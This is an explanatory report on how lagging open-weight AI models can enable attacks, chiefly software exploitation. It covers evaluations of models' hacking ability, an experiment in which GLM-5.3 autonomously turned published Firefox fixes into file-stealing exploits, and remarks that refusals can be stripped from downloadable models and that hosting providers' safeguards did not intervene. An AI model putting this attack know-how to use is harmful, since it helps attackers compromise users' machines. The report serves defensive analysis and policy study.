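# Where attackers can win with weaker AI: software flaws, propaganda, deepfakes and drones

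## When attack is cheaper than defense, and when a weaker model is enough

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies that make frontier models mostly keep the trained parameters private, so people have to use them through the company's own service, where the company can watch for misuse and cut users off. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer cannot recall such a model once people have copied it, and anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. A lagging model is one that is about as capable as frontier models were some months earlier. Open-weight models are the usual example because they have so far trailed the frontier by that much.

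Suppose a usurper, meaning a person or group trying to take or keep political power illegitimately, has downloaded the best open-weight model, while the software companies, election officials and armed forces on the other side have frontier models. The usurper loses any contest decided by who has the better model, but some contests may be decided by other things.

A contest is offense-dominant if an attacker can succeed at much lower cost than a defender must bear to prevent it. Every attack also has a capability threshold, the level of ability it requires, beyond which a better model adds little. If only a frontier model can carry out an attack, someone without one can't use it, even if it costs almost nothing. So each case has to be assessed separately on how the costs compare and on whether the weaker model meets the threshold.

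### Why attacking can cost less

An attacker may need only one success, while the defender has to cover everything. Attacks may also be quick while repairs are slow, or each attempt may cost less than each act of defense. These advantages often occur together, but a stronger model helps the defender much more against some than against others.

Software gives the cleanest illustration of needing only one success. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it to break into a system. Take a government with 1,000 computer systems, and call a system open if the attacker has an exploit that works on it. Suppose that each system has a 0.5% chance of being open, independently of the rest. The chance that any given system is closed is 0.995, the chance that all of them are closed is 0.995 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, and the chance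 that at least one is open is therefore

1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 0.993,

or about 99%. Now let the defenders use a frontier model to find and close nine openings in every ten, so that the share drops to 0.05%. The expected number of open systems falls from five to one half. The chance that at least one is open falls only to 1 − 0.9995^1000, about 39%. To bring it down to 1%, the defenders would have to get the share to roughly one system in 100,000, which is 500 times better than where they started. Software also changes, and new openings come with it. If the draw repeats every month at 39%, the chance that the attacker gets at least one opening during a year is back above 99%.

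This result depends heavily on the independence assumption, which is probably false for most real networks. Systems share operating systems, suppliers and administrators, so they tend to be open or closed together. Suppose the 1,000 systems come in 20 groups of 50, and each group runs identical software, so one flaw opens all 50. At the original 0.5%, the average number of open systems is still five. But the chance that at least one is open is now 1 − 0.995^20, a little under 10%, and the attacker then gets at least 50 systems at once. Shared software therefore makes break-ins rarer but larger, which hurts a thief who wants any one password file but might help a usurper who wants to disable a whole ministry on a particular night.

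The calculation also assumes that any system will do and that searching takes no time and carries no risk. A usurper who needs one particular machine, such as the one that holds the electoral roll, has a 0.5% chance of success before the defenders' tenfold improvement and a 0.05% chance after it. Probing a thousand systems to find the open one takes time and may set off alarms. Attackers also usually have more to do once they get in. Suppose the attack needs 32 further steps in a row and any failed step gives it away. An attacker who manages each step with probability 0.98 completes the chain about half the time, while one who manages each with probability 0.90 completes it about 3% of the time.

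Speed can favor the attacker even when there is only one system to defend. To repair a vulnerability, defenders must write a fix, test it, publish it and get it onto every affected machine. The patch gap, the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines, depends on how soon busy people install it. Suppose a published fix reveals enough for an attacker to build an exploit in three days, and the typical machine gets the fix after thirty. The attacker then has 27 days to use the exploit. Using a frontier model to write the fix in an hour instead of a week wouldn't shorten that window, which opens after the fix is published, so defenders can shorten it only by getting the fix installed sooner.

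The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spends to make it. If an attack costs $1,000 to launch and $50,000 to stop, the ratio is 50, and the attacker can afford to keep losing. The clearest example outside computing is the use of missiles to shoot down cheap attack drones. A high ratio doesn't guarantee that the attacker wins, since a defender with a hundred times the attacker's money can spend 50 times as much and stay solvent. It also matters whether the defender pays again for every attempt. Each missile can be fired only once, but a software fix keeps stopping the same attack at no further cost.

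When attempts are cheap, a weaker model can also be enough for the attacker. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. If a model fails nine times in ten but is 20 times cheaper to run than one that never fails, each success costs half as much. This holds only if the attacker loses nothing but computing time when an attempt fails.

### When an older model is good enough

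Write F(t) for the capability of the best frontier model at time t, and D(t) for the capability threshold that the defenses set at that time. An attacker whose model lags by L months has capability F(t − L). The lagging model is enough at time t if

F(t − L) ≥ D(t).

If the defenses don't change, D is constant, and every lagging model eventually passes it, as long as the frontier keeps rising and the lag doesn't keep growing with it. A lagging model gets there L months after the frontier model does. Those L months are the defenders' head start, when they have a capability that attackers don't yet have. After that, further progress at the frontier doesn't affect this attack unless defenders use it to change the defenses.

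The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which never changes between tests. It has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the first model to complete it was Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, in tests that AISI reported in April 2026. Within about four months, an open-weight model had also completed it. This was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July and which AISI tested jointly with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the network in one run out of ten. The strongest closed models finished it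 in six or seven out of ten, so the weaker model could complete the attack, but not yet reliably.

The security research firm Irregular saw the same order of events on a suite of long attack scenarios. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on the suite at the end of 2025, that closed models began to solve some scenarios in early 2026, and that Kimi K3 then did too.

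Defenders can also keep raising D. Suppose they use each new frontier model to strengthen their systems and need d months to put the results in place. Today's threshold then reflects the frontier of d months ago: D(t) = F(t − d). Since F rises over time, the lagging model is enough exactly when L ≤ d. This condition depends on how long developers of open-weight models take to catch up and how long defenders take to put a new capability to use, but not on the absolute level of AI. If the lag is five months, a defender who needs three months stays ahead, while one who needs eight is always three months behind.

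AISI's tests give some idea of how much a higher threshold helps defenders. With advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, AISI built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, though it had nearly mastered The Last Ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that it had the best result on The Last Ones in AISI's July comparison. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, then solved Zero Energy in every completed run, AISI reported on December 1. If the lag persists, downloadable models will do the same some months later, and real networks with that level of protection have until then to improve it.

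The formula understates the attacker's advantage because it treats defenders as a single party with a single threshold. If the attacker needs only one open system, the relevant D is that of the slowest of the thousand, perhaps a machine that nobody has updated in years. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that real attacks are much simpler than most of the puzzles in AI hacking tests, and that opportunistic criminals still profit from flaws that have been public for years. He had seen little sign that attackers routinely use AI to make exploits for flaws nobody else knows about. Opportunistic attackers don't need such exploits, and the threshold for attacking known flaws is low enough that many lagging models have probably passed it already.

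Capability thresholds are also gradual. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) scores models with a method that psychologists developed for human exams. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, a gap of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If a frontier model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points behind has odds of 1 to 10, or a chance of about 9%. Ten independent attempts would give it a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that lacks the necessary knowledge will tend to fail in the same way again. Even so, a patient attacker with a small budget can get results from a model that seems slightly too weak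 for the task.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the most detailed public measurement of L. AISI tested two open-weight models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and compared each with earlier closed models to find the one whose results it matched. The lag is the time between the closed model's release and the open-weight model's release.

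The test included 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking web applications and breaking cryptography. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need, from 18 that a technically trained newcomer could typically solve to eight that require ten years or more in the field. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

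The open-weight models did worse on the simulated networks. In ten runs at The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier to begin with. AISI can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. It also gives the networks less weight because there are only a few of them.

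Across both kinds of test, AISI's July estimate of the lag is 4 to 7 months. It had earlier found a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI warned that the July estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

The older level of ability also cost less with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro than with Opus. At advertised prices, a network run that used the full allowance of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The per-task prices are the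 better guide because they compare equal results. One network run with Opus costs as much as about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the extra runs add little if the cheaper model gets stuck at the same step each time.

The networks had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that beats one of them might do much worse against a company with a competent security team. The effect on the lag is less clear. If live defenders hinder clumsy attackers more than skilled ones, the true gap is wider than the measured one. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, which would make the true gap narrower.

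CAISI reached nearly the same conclusion about GLM-5.2 with different tests. It downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers and, in a July 8 report, judged the model's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February. The model's overall ability was further behind, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was still well behind the best models of the day. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine and awards credit for each stage it reaches toward a full exploit. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

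CAISI measured these capability scores with the closed models' service-level safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, and anyone who runs it privately can remove its refusals altogether. So a usurper must choose between a lagging model that will do the work and a frontier model that may refuse.

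The size of the lag depends a good deal on the test. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in overall ability, while AISI, using narrow cyber tasks, put it five months behind. The lag also changes over time. Both institutes measure from one release date to another, so their figures describe the lag on the day an open-weight model comes out. The model then falls further behind with each new frontier release, until another open-weight model replaces it.

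Several measurements have followed since July. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. But it never ran arbitrary code in Chrome's engine, the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

By September Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that it could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do this five months earlier. Fasano and Fleischer's team works at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers also ranked GLM-5.3 high. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for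 an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). On an index that combines cyber test results, it was level with the best closed models of six to seven months before (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Anthropic had at first limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and on any of these estimates their head start was a matter of months.

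The newest figures are for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October and made available for download in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated December 8, compares it with an Anthropic model from June on three new networks with stronger protection than The Last Ones. The two did about equally well, though neither completed AISI's hardest network. Kimi launched four months after the Anthropic model and became downloadable a month later, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the three networks had real-time antivirus software on every machine and its weaker login methods turned off, and puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. A downloadable model can now get through noticeably better defenses than in July.

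A developer can try to lengthen the lag on purpose. Moonshot says it removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training before the open release. On the company's own set of exploit tasks, the released version solved 81%, a version that kept the material solved 90.5%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the material erased about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. By Moonshot's count, a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could have looked to that model for the missing skill.

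AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months, and the later figures that build on it, cover only cyber tasks, and AISI cautions against applying them to anything else. Estimates of the lag in general ability fall in a similar range. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its combined index of model capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and another open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. But general benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well a model can win over voters or steer drones. And if models became good enough for a particular kind of attack years ago, it would hardly matter whether the lag was three months or ten.

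## Firefox, autumn 2026: an open-weight model turns published fixes into attacks

Firefox is an open-source web browser, and its maker, Mozilla, develops it in public. When an engineer repairs a vulnerability, anyone can read the changed lines in Mozilla's code repository, often days or weeks before the repair reaches Firefox's roughly 200 million users. Mozilla first has to combine the repair with everyone else's changes, test the result and ship it as a new version. If Mozilla held every repair back until release day, most developers would be writing and testing code that differed from what was about to ship.

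Firefox downloads updates in the background but applies them only when the browser restarts. The patch gap therefore includes users' delay in restarting as well as Mozilla's delay in releasing the new version. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI showed that an open-weight model could exploit Mozilla's delay.

### Why a fix gives the flaw away

Mozilla tries to keep attackers from noticing which code changes fix security flaws. It describes these fixes in the repository as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German account of Epoch's work. It also restricts access to the original bug reports until most users have updated (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). But the code stays visible, so an attacker can compare the old and new versions to learn where to look and roughly what to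 look for. For example, if the new code checks the length of some input and the old code didn't, the old code probably misbehaves when the input is too long.

People have turned published fixes into attacks for decades, but it used to take experts a long time. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples. An N-day is a vulnerability that is already public but that not everyone has fixed. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix. When the security company Mandiant studied 25 such vulnerabilities in 2020, it found attackers had needed a month or more to exploit 16 of them. A defender who updated within a couple of weeks was usually safe.

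### What GLM-5.3 did

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarizes the Epoch experiment, in which the attacker was GLM-5.3, the lagging model from Z.ai. Z.ai had held back the model's weights for two weeks in August to strengthen its safeguards because it was worried about the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

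For each version of Firefox, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 the browser, a few simple tools and all the information that was public on the day that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release, then let it work on its own. KIberblick reports that the model itself picked out the security-relevant changes, chose which flaws to use and decided how to combine them.

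The goal was a web page that would read a file on the visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded, without a click. An attacker with that access could also steal saved passwords and login cookies, the files that keep a visitor signed in, and use them to get into some of the visitor's accounts.

GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to find an exploit, and its fastest success took about 12. It built working attacks on all six versions that were current between September 17 and October 26: 156.0, 156.0.1, 157.0, 157.0.1, 158.0 and 158.0.1. After setup, attacking each version cost about $1,000 in compute, but the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000. The attacks could read files but not run arbitrary code on the victim's machine, as the Russian magazine Компьютерра notes in *Открытая ИИ-модель превращает исправления Firefox в инструмент для взлома* (2026).

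One flaw was not enough to reach the file. Browsers display web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker normally needs one flaw to take over that process and another to get out of it. These layers of protection can stop even strong models. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes AI models that tried to get around some of them and failed. In one of the Epoch runs, GLM-5.3 worked out a memory flaw from an upcoming fix and could then read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the file. The model then added more stages to the attack, diagnosing crashes and abandoning approaches that didn't work, until the page reached the file.

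All the attacks on the most recent versions combined a patch-gap flaw with a separate, unpublished flaw. GLM-5.3 found this second flaw without help in every attempt. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on October 27.

### The failure against Chrome

Ament and colleagues also spent about $100,000 trying similar attacks on Google's browser, Chrome, and none succeeded. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from such attacks, because they think better prompts or a more capable open-weight model might have worked. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro, which can now be downloaded, as a candidate.

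The failure against Chrome shows that the same model with a similar budget can fail even when it can read the fixes, since most of Chrome's code is public too. Chrome's protections may be harder to get through, its pending fixes may have exposed less useful flaws, or there may have been no convenient unpublished flaw like the one in Firefox. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Kimi K3's failure to run arbitrary code in Chrome's engine on ExploitBench is some evidence that attacking Chrome takes a more capable model. If that is the reason, Chrome's advantage over Firefox may last only until open-weight models catch up.

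### How much the setup contributed

Epoch's researchers say they designed the setup to mimic an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The instructions they gave the model fit that description better than their budget does. Much of the money went into preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment where the model could test its attacks. A lone hobbyist would probably have given up long before spending $100,000, and someone less skilled might not have built a working environment.

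But the sum is small for a usurper with wealthy backers, and most of it is a one-time cost. An attacker who spent $100,000 on preparation and then $1,000 on each weekly Firefox update for a year would spend $152,000 in total, or about $2,900 per version. Some of Epoch's spending also went on finding out what would work, and anyone who repeats the experiment now knows that it can be done.

The instruction to look for unreleased fixes was a hint, but an obvious one to anyone who has heard of the patch gap. The offline environment probably helped more, because it gave the model feedback on failed attempts and let it try again. An attacker can build a similar environment, since Firefox is free to download.

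A better reason for caution about the result is that the attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox all relied on the same unpublished flaw, so they were not independent successes. Six successes out of six therefore don't show that the method will work on every version. If Mozilla had happened to fix that flaw in September, the later attacks would have needed a different one, and nobody knows how often GLM-5.3 would have found one. Epoch's researchers expect Firefox 159 to be at least substantially harder to attack this way, but it is still an open question whether similar attacks work against it.

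The experiment also stopped once the file left the test machine. A real attacker has to get the right person to open the page in Firefox during the days when the attack works. A usurper who wants the interior minister's email can't count on that, but one who would settle for the email of any of a few hundred officials has much better odds.

The researchers described the task as a security exercise and otherwise behaved like real attackers. The safeguards of the companies hosting the model did nothing to stop them, and no provider, including Z.ai, refused or intervened.

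### A stronger model or a faster release

In autumn 2026, a lagging open-weight model turned published Firefox fixes into attacks, even though Mozilla's engineers had been searching the browser with frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI since February. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla credits an early version of Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same part of 2025.

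One reason is that a published fix helps attackers find the flaw it repairs. Finding a deep flaw in millions of lines of code may take a frontier model, but working it out from a few changed lines takes much less skill. Publishing a fix therefore lowers the capability needed to attack anyone who hasn't yet received it. Mozilla has already seen signs of this. Antipov reports that GLM-5.3 appears able to turn some of the fixes for flaws found by stronger models into attacks. So a defender who uses a better model to find and fix more flaws also gives attackers more information, which is harmless only if the fixes reach users quickly.

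Mozilla now releases Firefox updates much faster. Xiao and colleagues found that fixes shipped in February and March had waited a median of 19 days between appearing in the repository and being released. Mozilla then moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly. In July it announced that it would also shorten the interval between main versions, a change that Sylvestre Ledru, a Mozilla director, called an experiment for now (TechSpot, *Firefox is switching to a faster release schedule*, 2026). The change took effect in September and halved the interval to about two weeks. Google has made similar changes and also ships Chrome updates every week.

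Epoch's attacks worked on the faster release schedule. The six versions were current for a total of 40 days, or just under a week each. An attacker who started on release day and took the full 48 hours would have had four to five days to use the attack before the next update, or longer if that update didn't include the relevant fix. One who took 12 hours would have had about six days. To prevent this through speed alone, Mozilla would have to get fixes to users faster than an attacker could build the attack, perhaps within half a day. Bobby Holley, the Mozilla engineer whose post Antipov describes, says that browsers need several days of testing before release. A better defending model might shorten the testing, but users would still have to restart their browsers.

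A stronger model could have helped Mozilla more with the unpublished flaw. If Mozilla's searches had found and fixed it by early September, the attacks on the most recent versions would have lacked a stage. The searches evidently hadn't yet found everything. Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, counts 167 security patches in Firefox 159. Less than two weeks after that release, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found another 81 undisclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox, as EconoTimes reported in *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Mozilla may be working through a finite stock of old flaws, in which case the defenders' position should improve over time, or each better model may find more flaws that earlier ones missed.

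Mozilla now plans to stagger its fixes so that the exposed periods for different layers of the browser don't overlap. Until now it has often fixed flaws in different layers at the same time. Firefox 158, for example, fixed 77 flaws, including sandbox escapes and memory bugs, according to eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026). Someone reading those fixes before the release might have found every part of a chain in one place. If the fixes were staggered, an attacker could learn one part of the chain from them but would have to find the rest independently, in code that frontier models had already searched. Epoch's researchers also recommend not fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could chain them.

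Staggering alone wouldn't have stopped GLM-5.3, which found the missing part on its own. Attackers would have to find new flaws instead of only reading fixes, and how much that helps depends on how many new flaws are left. Staggering may also do harm, since any fix that Mozilla delays leaves a known flaw open for longer. Mozilla says it doesn't want to slow down repairs and has not announced when the new system will start.

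Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between offense and defense. PentesterLab, a company that trains security testers, argued in a July post (2026) that defenders still have the edge because they can improve their code every week and regularly break attackers' chains. It also conceded that AI has made it much easier to turn small pieces of public information into exploits. Firefox 159 broke one such chain, but only after about six weeks in which every version was vulnerable.

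### Whether secrecy helps

Epoch's other main recommendation is to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship. Mozilla has taken a small step in this direction by going back to keeping the tests for its fixes secret until release. Engineers usually write such a test to check whether a flaw has come back, but it can also show an attacker how to trigger the flaw. Hiding the tests is unlikely to be enough by itself. Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave Mythos Preview 18 published fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine with the tests removed, and the model still built eight working exploits in about 12 hours. It had the first within an hour, 18 days before Mozilla released the version that contained the fix. These exploits were easier to build than Epoch's because they ran against the engine on its own rather than the whole browser.

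Keeping the code secret altogether is a stronger measure, and Microsoft does this with Windows. Its customers get programs in a form that computers can run, without the readable source code. But an attacker can still compare the program before and after an update, and software can translate both versions back into something resembling source code. Xiao and colleagues tested how well this works on 21 vulnerabilities in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. They gave the models the old and new programs, a machine-made reconstruction of the code, a list of changed functions and Microsoft's short public notes. All the flaws let someone who already has limited access to a computer take full control of it.

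Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours. For eight of them it built a complete exploit that took full control, at an average cost of about $2,000. That is a success rate of 38%, compared with 44% on the Firefox fixes, so the lack of source code doesn't seem to have protected Windows much. The weaker models did much worse. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 produced two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows, though it could crash Windows through 15 of the flaws. The targets differ too much for a clean comparison, but the results suggest that keeping source code secret raises the capability an attacker's model needs, enough to stop a somewhat weaker model but not a frontier one. Epoch has not tried open-weight models on closed-source software. Mythos Preview dates from April, so if open-weight models trail the frontier by the usual lag, they can already do this or soon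 will.

Keeping a fix secret is more useful before release than after. Microsoft's fixes become visible to attackers only on the day customers can start installing them. If Mozilla kept its fixes private until release, it would remove the part of the gap that GLM-5.3 used, but fewer people would check each fix. Users would still take time to install updates. Even with Microsoft's automatic service for organizations, an update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the enrolled machines, and the forced restart comes only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight attacks before any of those machines received the update.

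Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, because it updates itself and a restart takes seconds. Epoch's researchers worry more about phone operating systems and router firmware, where fixes often take weeks or months to arrive. Many of these devices run on the Linux kernel, whose code and fixes are public. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and developed 948 working exploits that give an attacker greater control of a machine. Once a downloadable model can do the same, a phone that gets its fix three months late will be exposed to attack for nearly all of that time.

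## Project Glasswing: defenders search for flaws first with a stronger model

Mozilla was one of the few organizations that could use Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 but didn't release it to the public. Selected defenders got access through Project Glasswing, a consortium of technology companies. They planned to use the model to find and repair as many vulnerabilities in critical software as possible before attackers had a model that could exploit them. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open source security organizations.

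### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's earlier models were already good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them. Anthropic had asked Opus 4.6 to build exploits for flaws that it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and that Mozilla had since patched. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview built working exploits 181 times and got partial control of the program another 29 times. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, give this ability as one of Anthropic's main reasons for choosing Glasswing over a general release. They were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete one.

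Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes a debate over whether Mythos Preview would make hacking much easier or whether Anthropic was hyping an ordinary improvement. Mozilla credited the model with finding 271 flaws, which was early evidence from outside Anthropic of what the model could do.

Glasswing's partners later found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. At the launch, Anthropic had already reported thousands across every major operating system and browser, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. These counts include flaws that may not have been fixed, since work can stall at any step between finding a flaw and installing the fix. Mozilla has a large paid staff and fixed its 271 flaws in time for a single release, but a project with two volunteer maintainers can't fix that many so quickly.

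OpenAI runs a parallel program called Daybreak. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using the models that are best at building exploits (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). In June, OpenAI made its GPT-5.5-Cyber model more capable and less likely to refuse security work, and it outperformed Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview, on key benchmarks (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026)). Approved defenders therefore had a choice of strong models.

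### More searching helps attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that giving everyone better tools for finding flaws changes the balance between attackers and defenders. They say that when both sides invest more, attackers tend to benefit while investment is low and defenders once it is high.

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a country that builds a wall along its border. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because an invader can concentrate on the gap. The German army exploited such a gap in 1940 when it went around the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that didn't extend along the Belgian border. They think the conflict might have gone notably better for France if both sides had spent twice as much.

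For software, their model has N flaws in total. The attacker's effort is enough to find A of them and the defender's is enough to find D. The number the attacker can expect to know and the defender not to know is

A × (N − D) / N,

where neither A nor D can exceed N. Three assumptions make this formula simple. What one side finds doesn't depend on what the other finds, nobody adds new flaws during the period, and each side's finds grow in proportion to its effort until none are left.

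Take 100 flaws and suppose that each side finds a share q of them. The attacker then holds

100 × q × (1 − q)

flaws unknown to the defender. At q = 0.1 that is 9, since the defender has probably found only one of the attacker's ten. At q = 0.5 it rises to 25. At q = 0.9 it is back to 9, and at q = 0.99 it is about 1. A tool that doubles both sides' finds from 10% to 20% takes the attacker from 9 usable flaws to 16, while one that doubles them from 45% to 90% takes the attacker from about 25 to 9.

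Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the model to automated flaw-finding, which was then at an early stage. They thought its short-term effect was ambiguous, but they expected it to favor defense decisively in the long run if the tools became good enough to find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. They also suggested that highly optimized tools might find the same flaws as one another more often than human searchers do, which would favor the defender.

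In their model, everyone who wants a flaw fixed counts as a single defender, and a flaw that both sides have found is no longer of use to the attacker. The second simplification matters more for Glasswing because it equates finding a flaw with fixing it.

### A lagging attacker and an unfinished repair job

Glasswing was supposed to let defenders find more flaws than attackers could. Suppose the defender's frontier model finds 90 of 100 flaws and the attacker's lagging model finds 50. If the searches are independent, the defender has missed a tenth of the attacker's 50, which leaves 5 usable flaws. An attacker who could also find 90 would have had 9. The lag therefore removes fewer than half of the attacker's usable flaws, and a single flaw may be enough for an attack.

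The defender does much better if the searches overlap completely. Perhaps some flaws are easier to find than others, and the stronger model finds everything the weaker one does plus 40 more. The attacker would then have no flaws left to exploit.

Now suppose that only 60% of the flaws the defender finds are fixed on the machines people use, and that the unfixed ones are a random selection. Even with complete overlap, 40% of the attacker's 50 flaws still work, which is 20. With independent searches, 23 still work, because the defender missed 5 and found another 18 that didn't get fixed. Complete overlap therefore reduces the attacker's working flaws by only three. Raising the repair rate from 60% to 90% reduces them by more than 13, even if the searches stay independent.

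A low repair rate can also eliminate the benefit that Garfinkel and Dafoe expect from heavy investment. Suppose there are 100 flaws, each side finds a share q of them, and a share f of those the defender finds are fixed. The attacker then has 100 × q × (1 − f × q) usable flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if all finds get fixed | Usable flaws if 60% get fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
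| 50% | 25 | 35 |
| 90% | 9 | 41 |
| 99% | 1 | 40 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, the number of unfixed flaws that attackers find drops toward zero as both sides get close to finding 100% of flaws. If defenders fix 60% of their finds, the number hardly drops. If they fix half or fewer, it keeps rising as both sides get better at searching.

A better search may even lower the repair rate. Suppose maintainers have time to repair 50 flaws, however many reports they receive. The attacker is left with 25 usable flaws if each side finds half of the 100, and 45 if each finds 90%. Maintainers can reduce the harm by fixing the most dangerous flaws first, if they can tell which those are.

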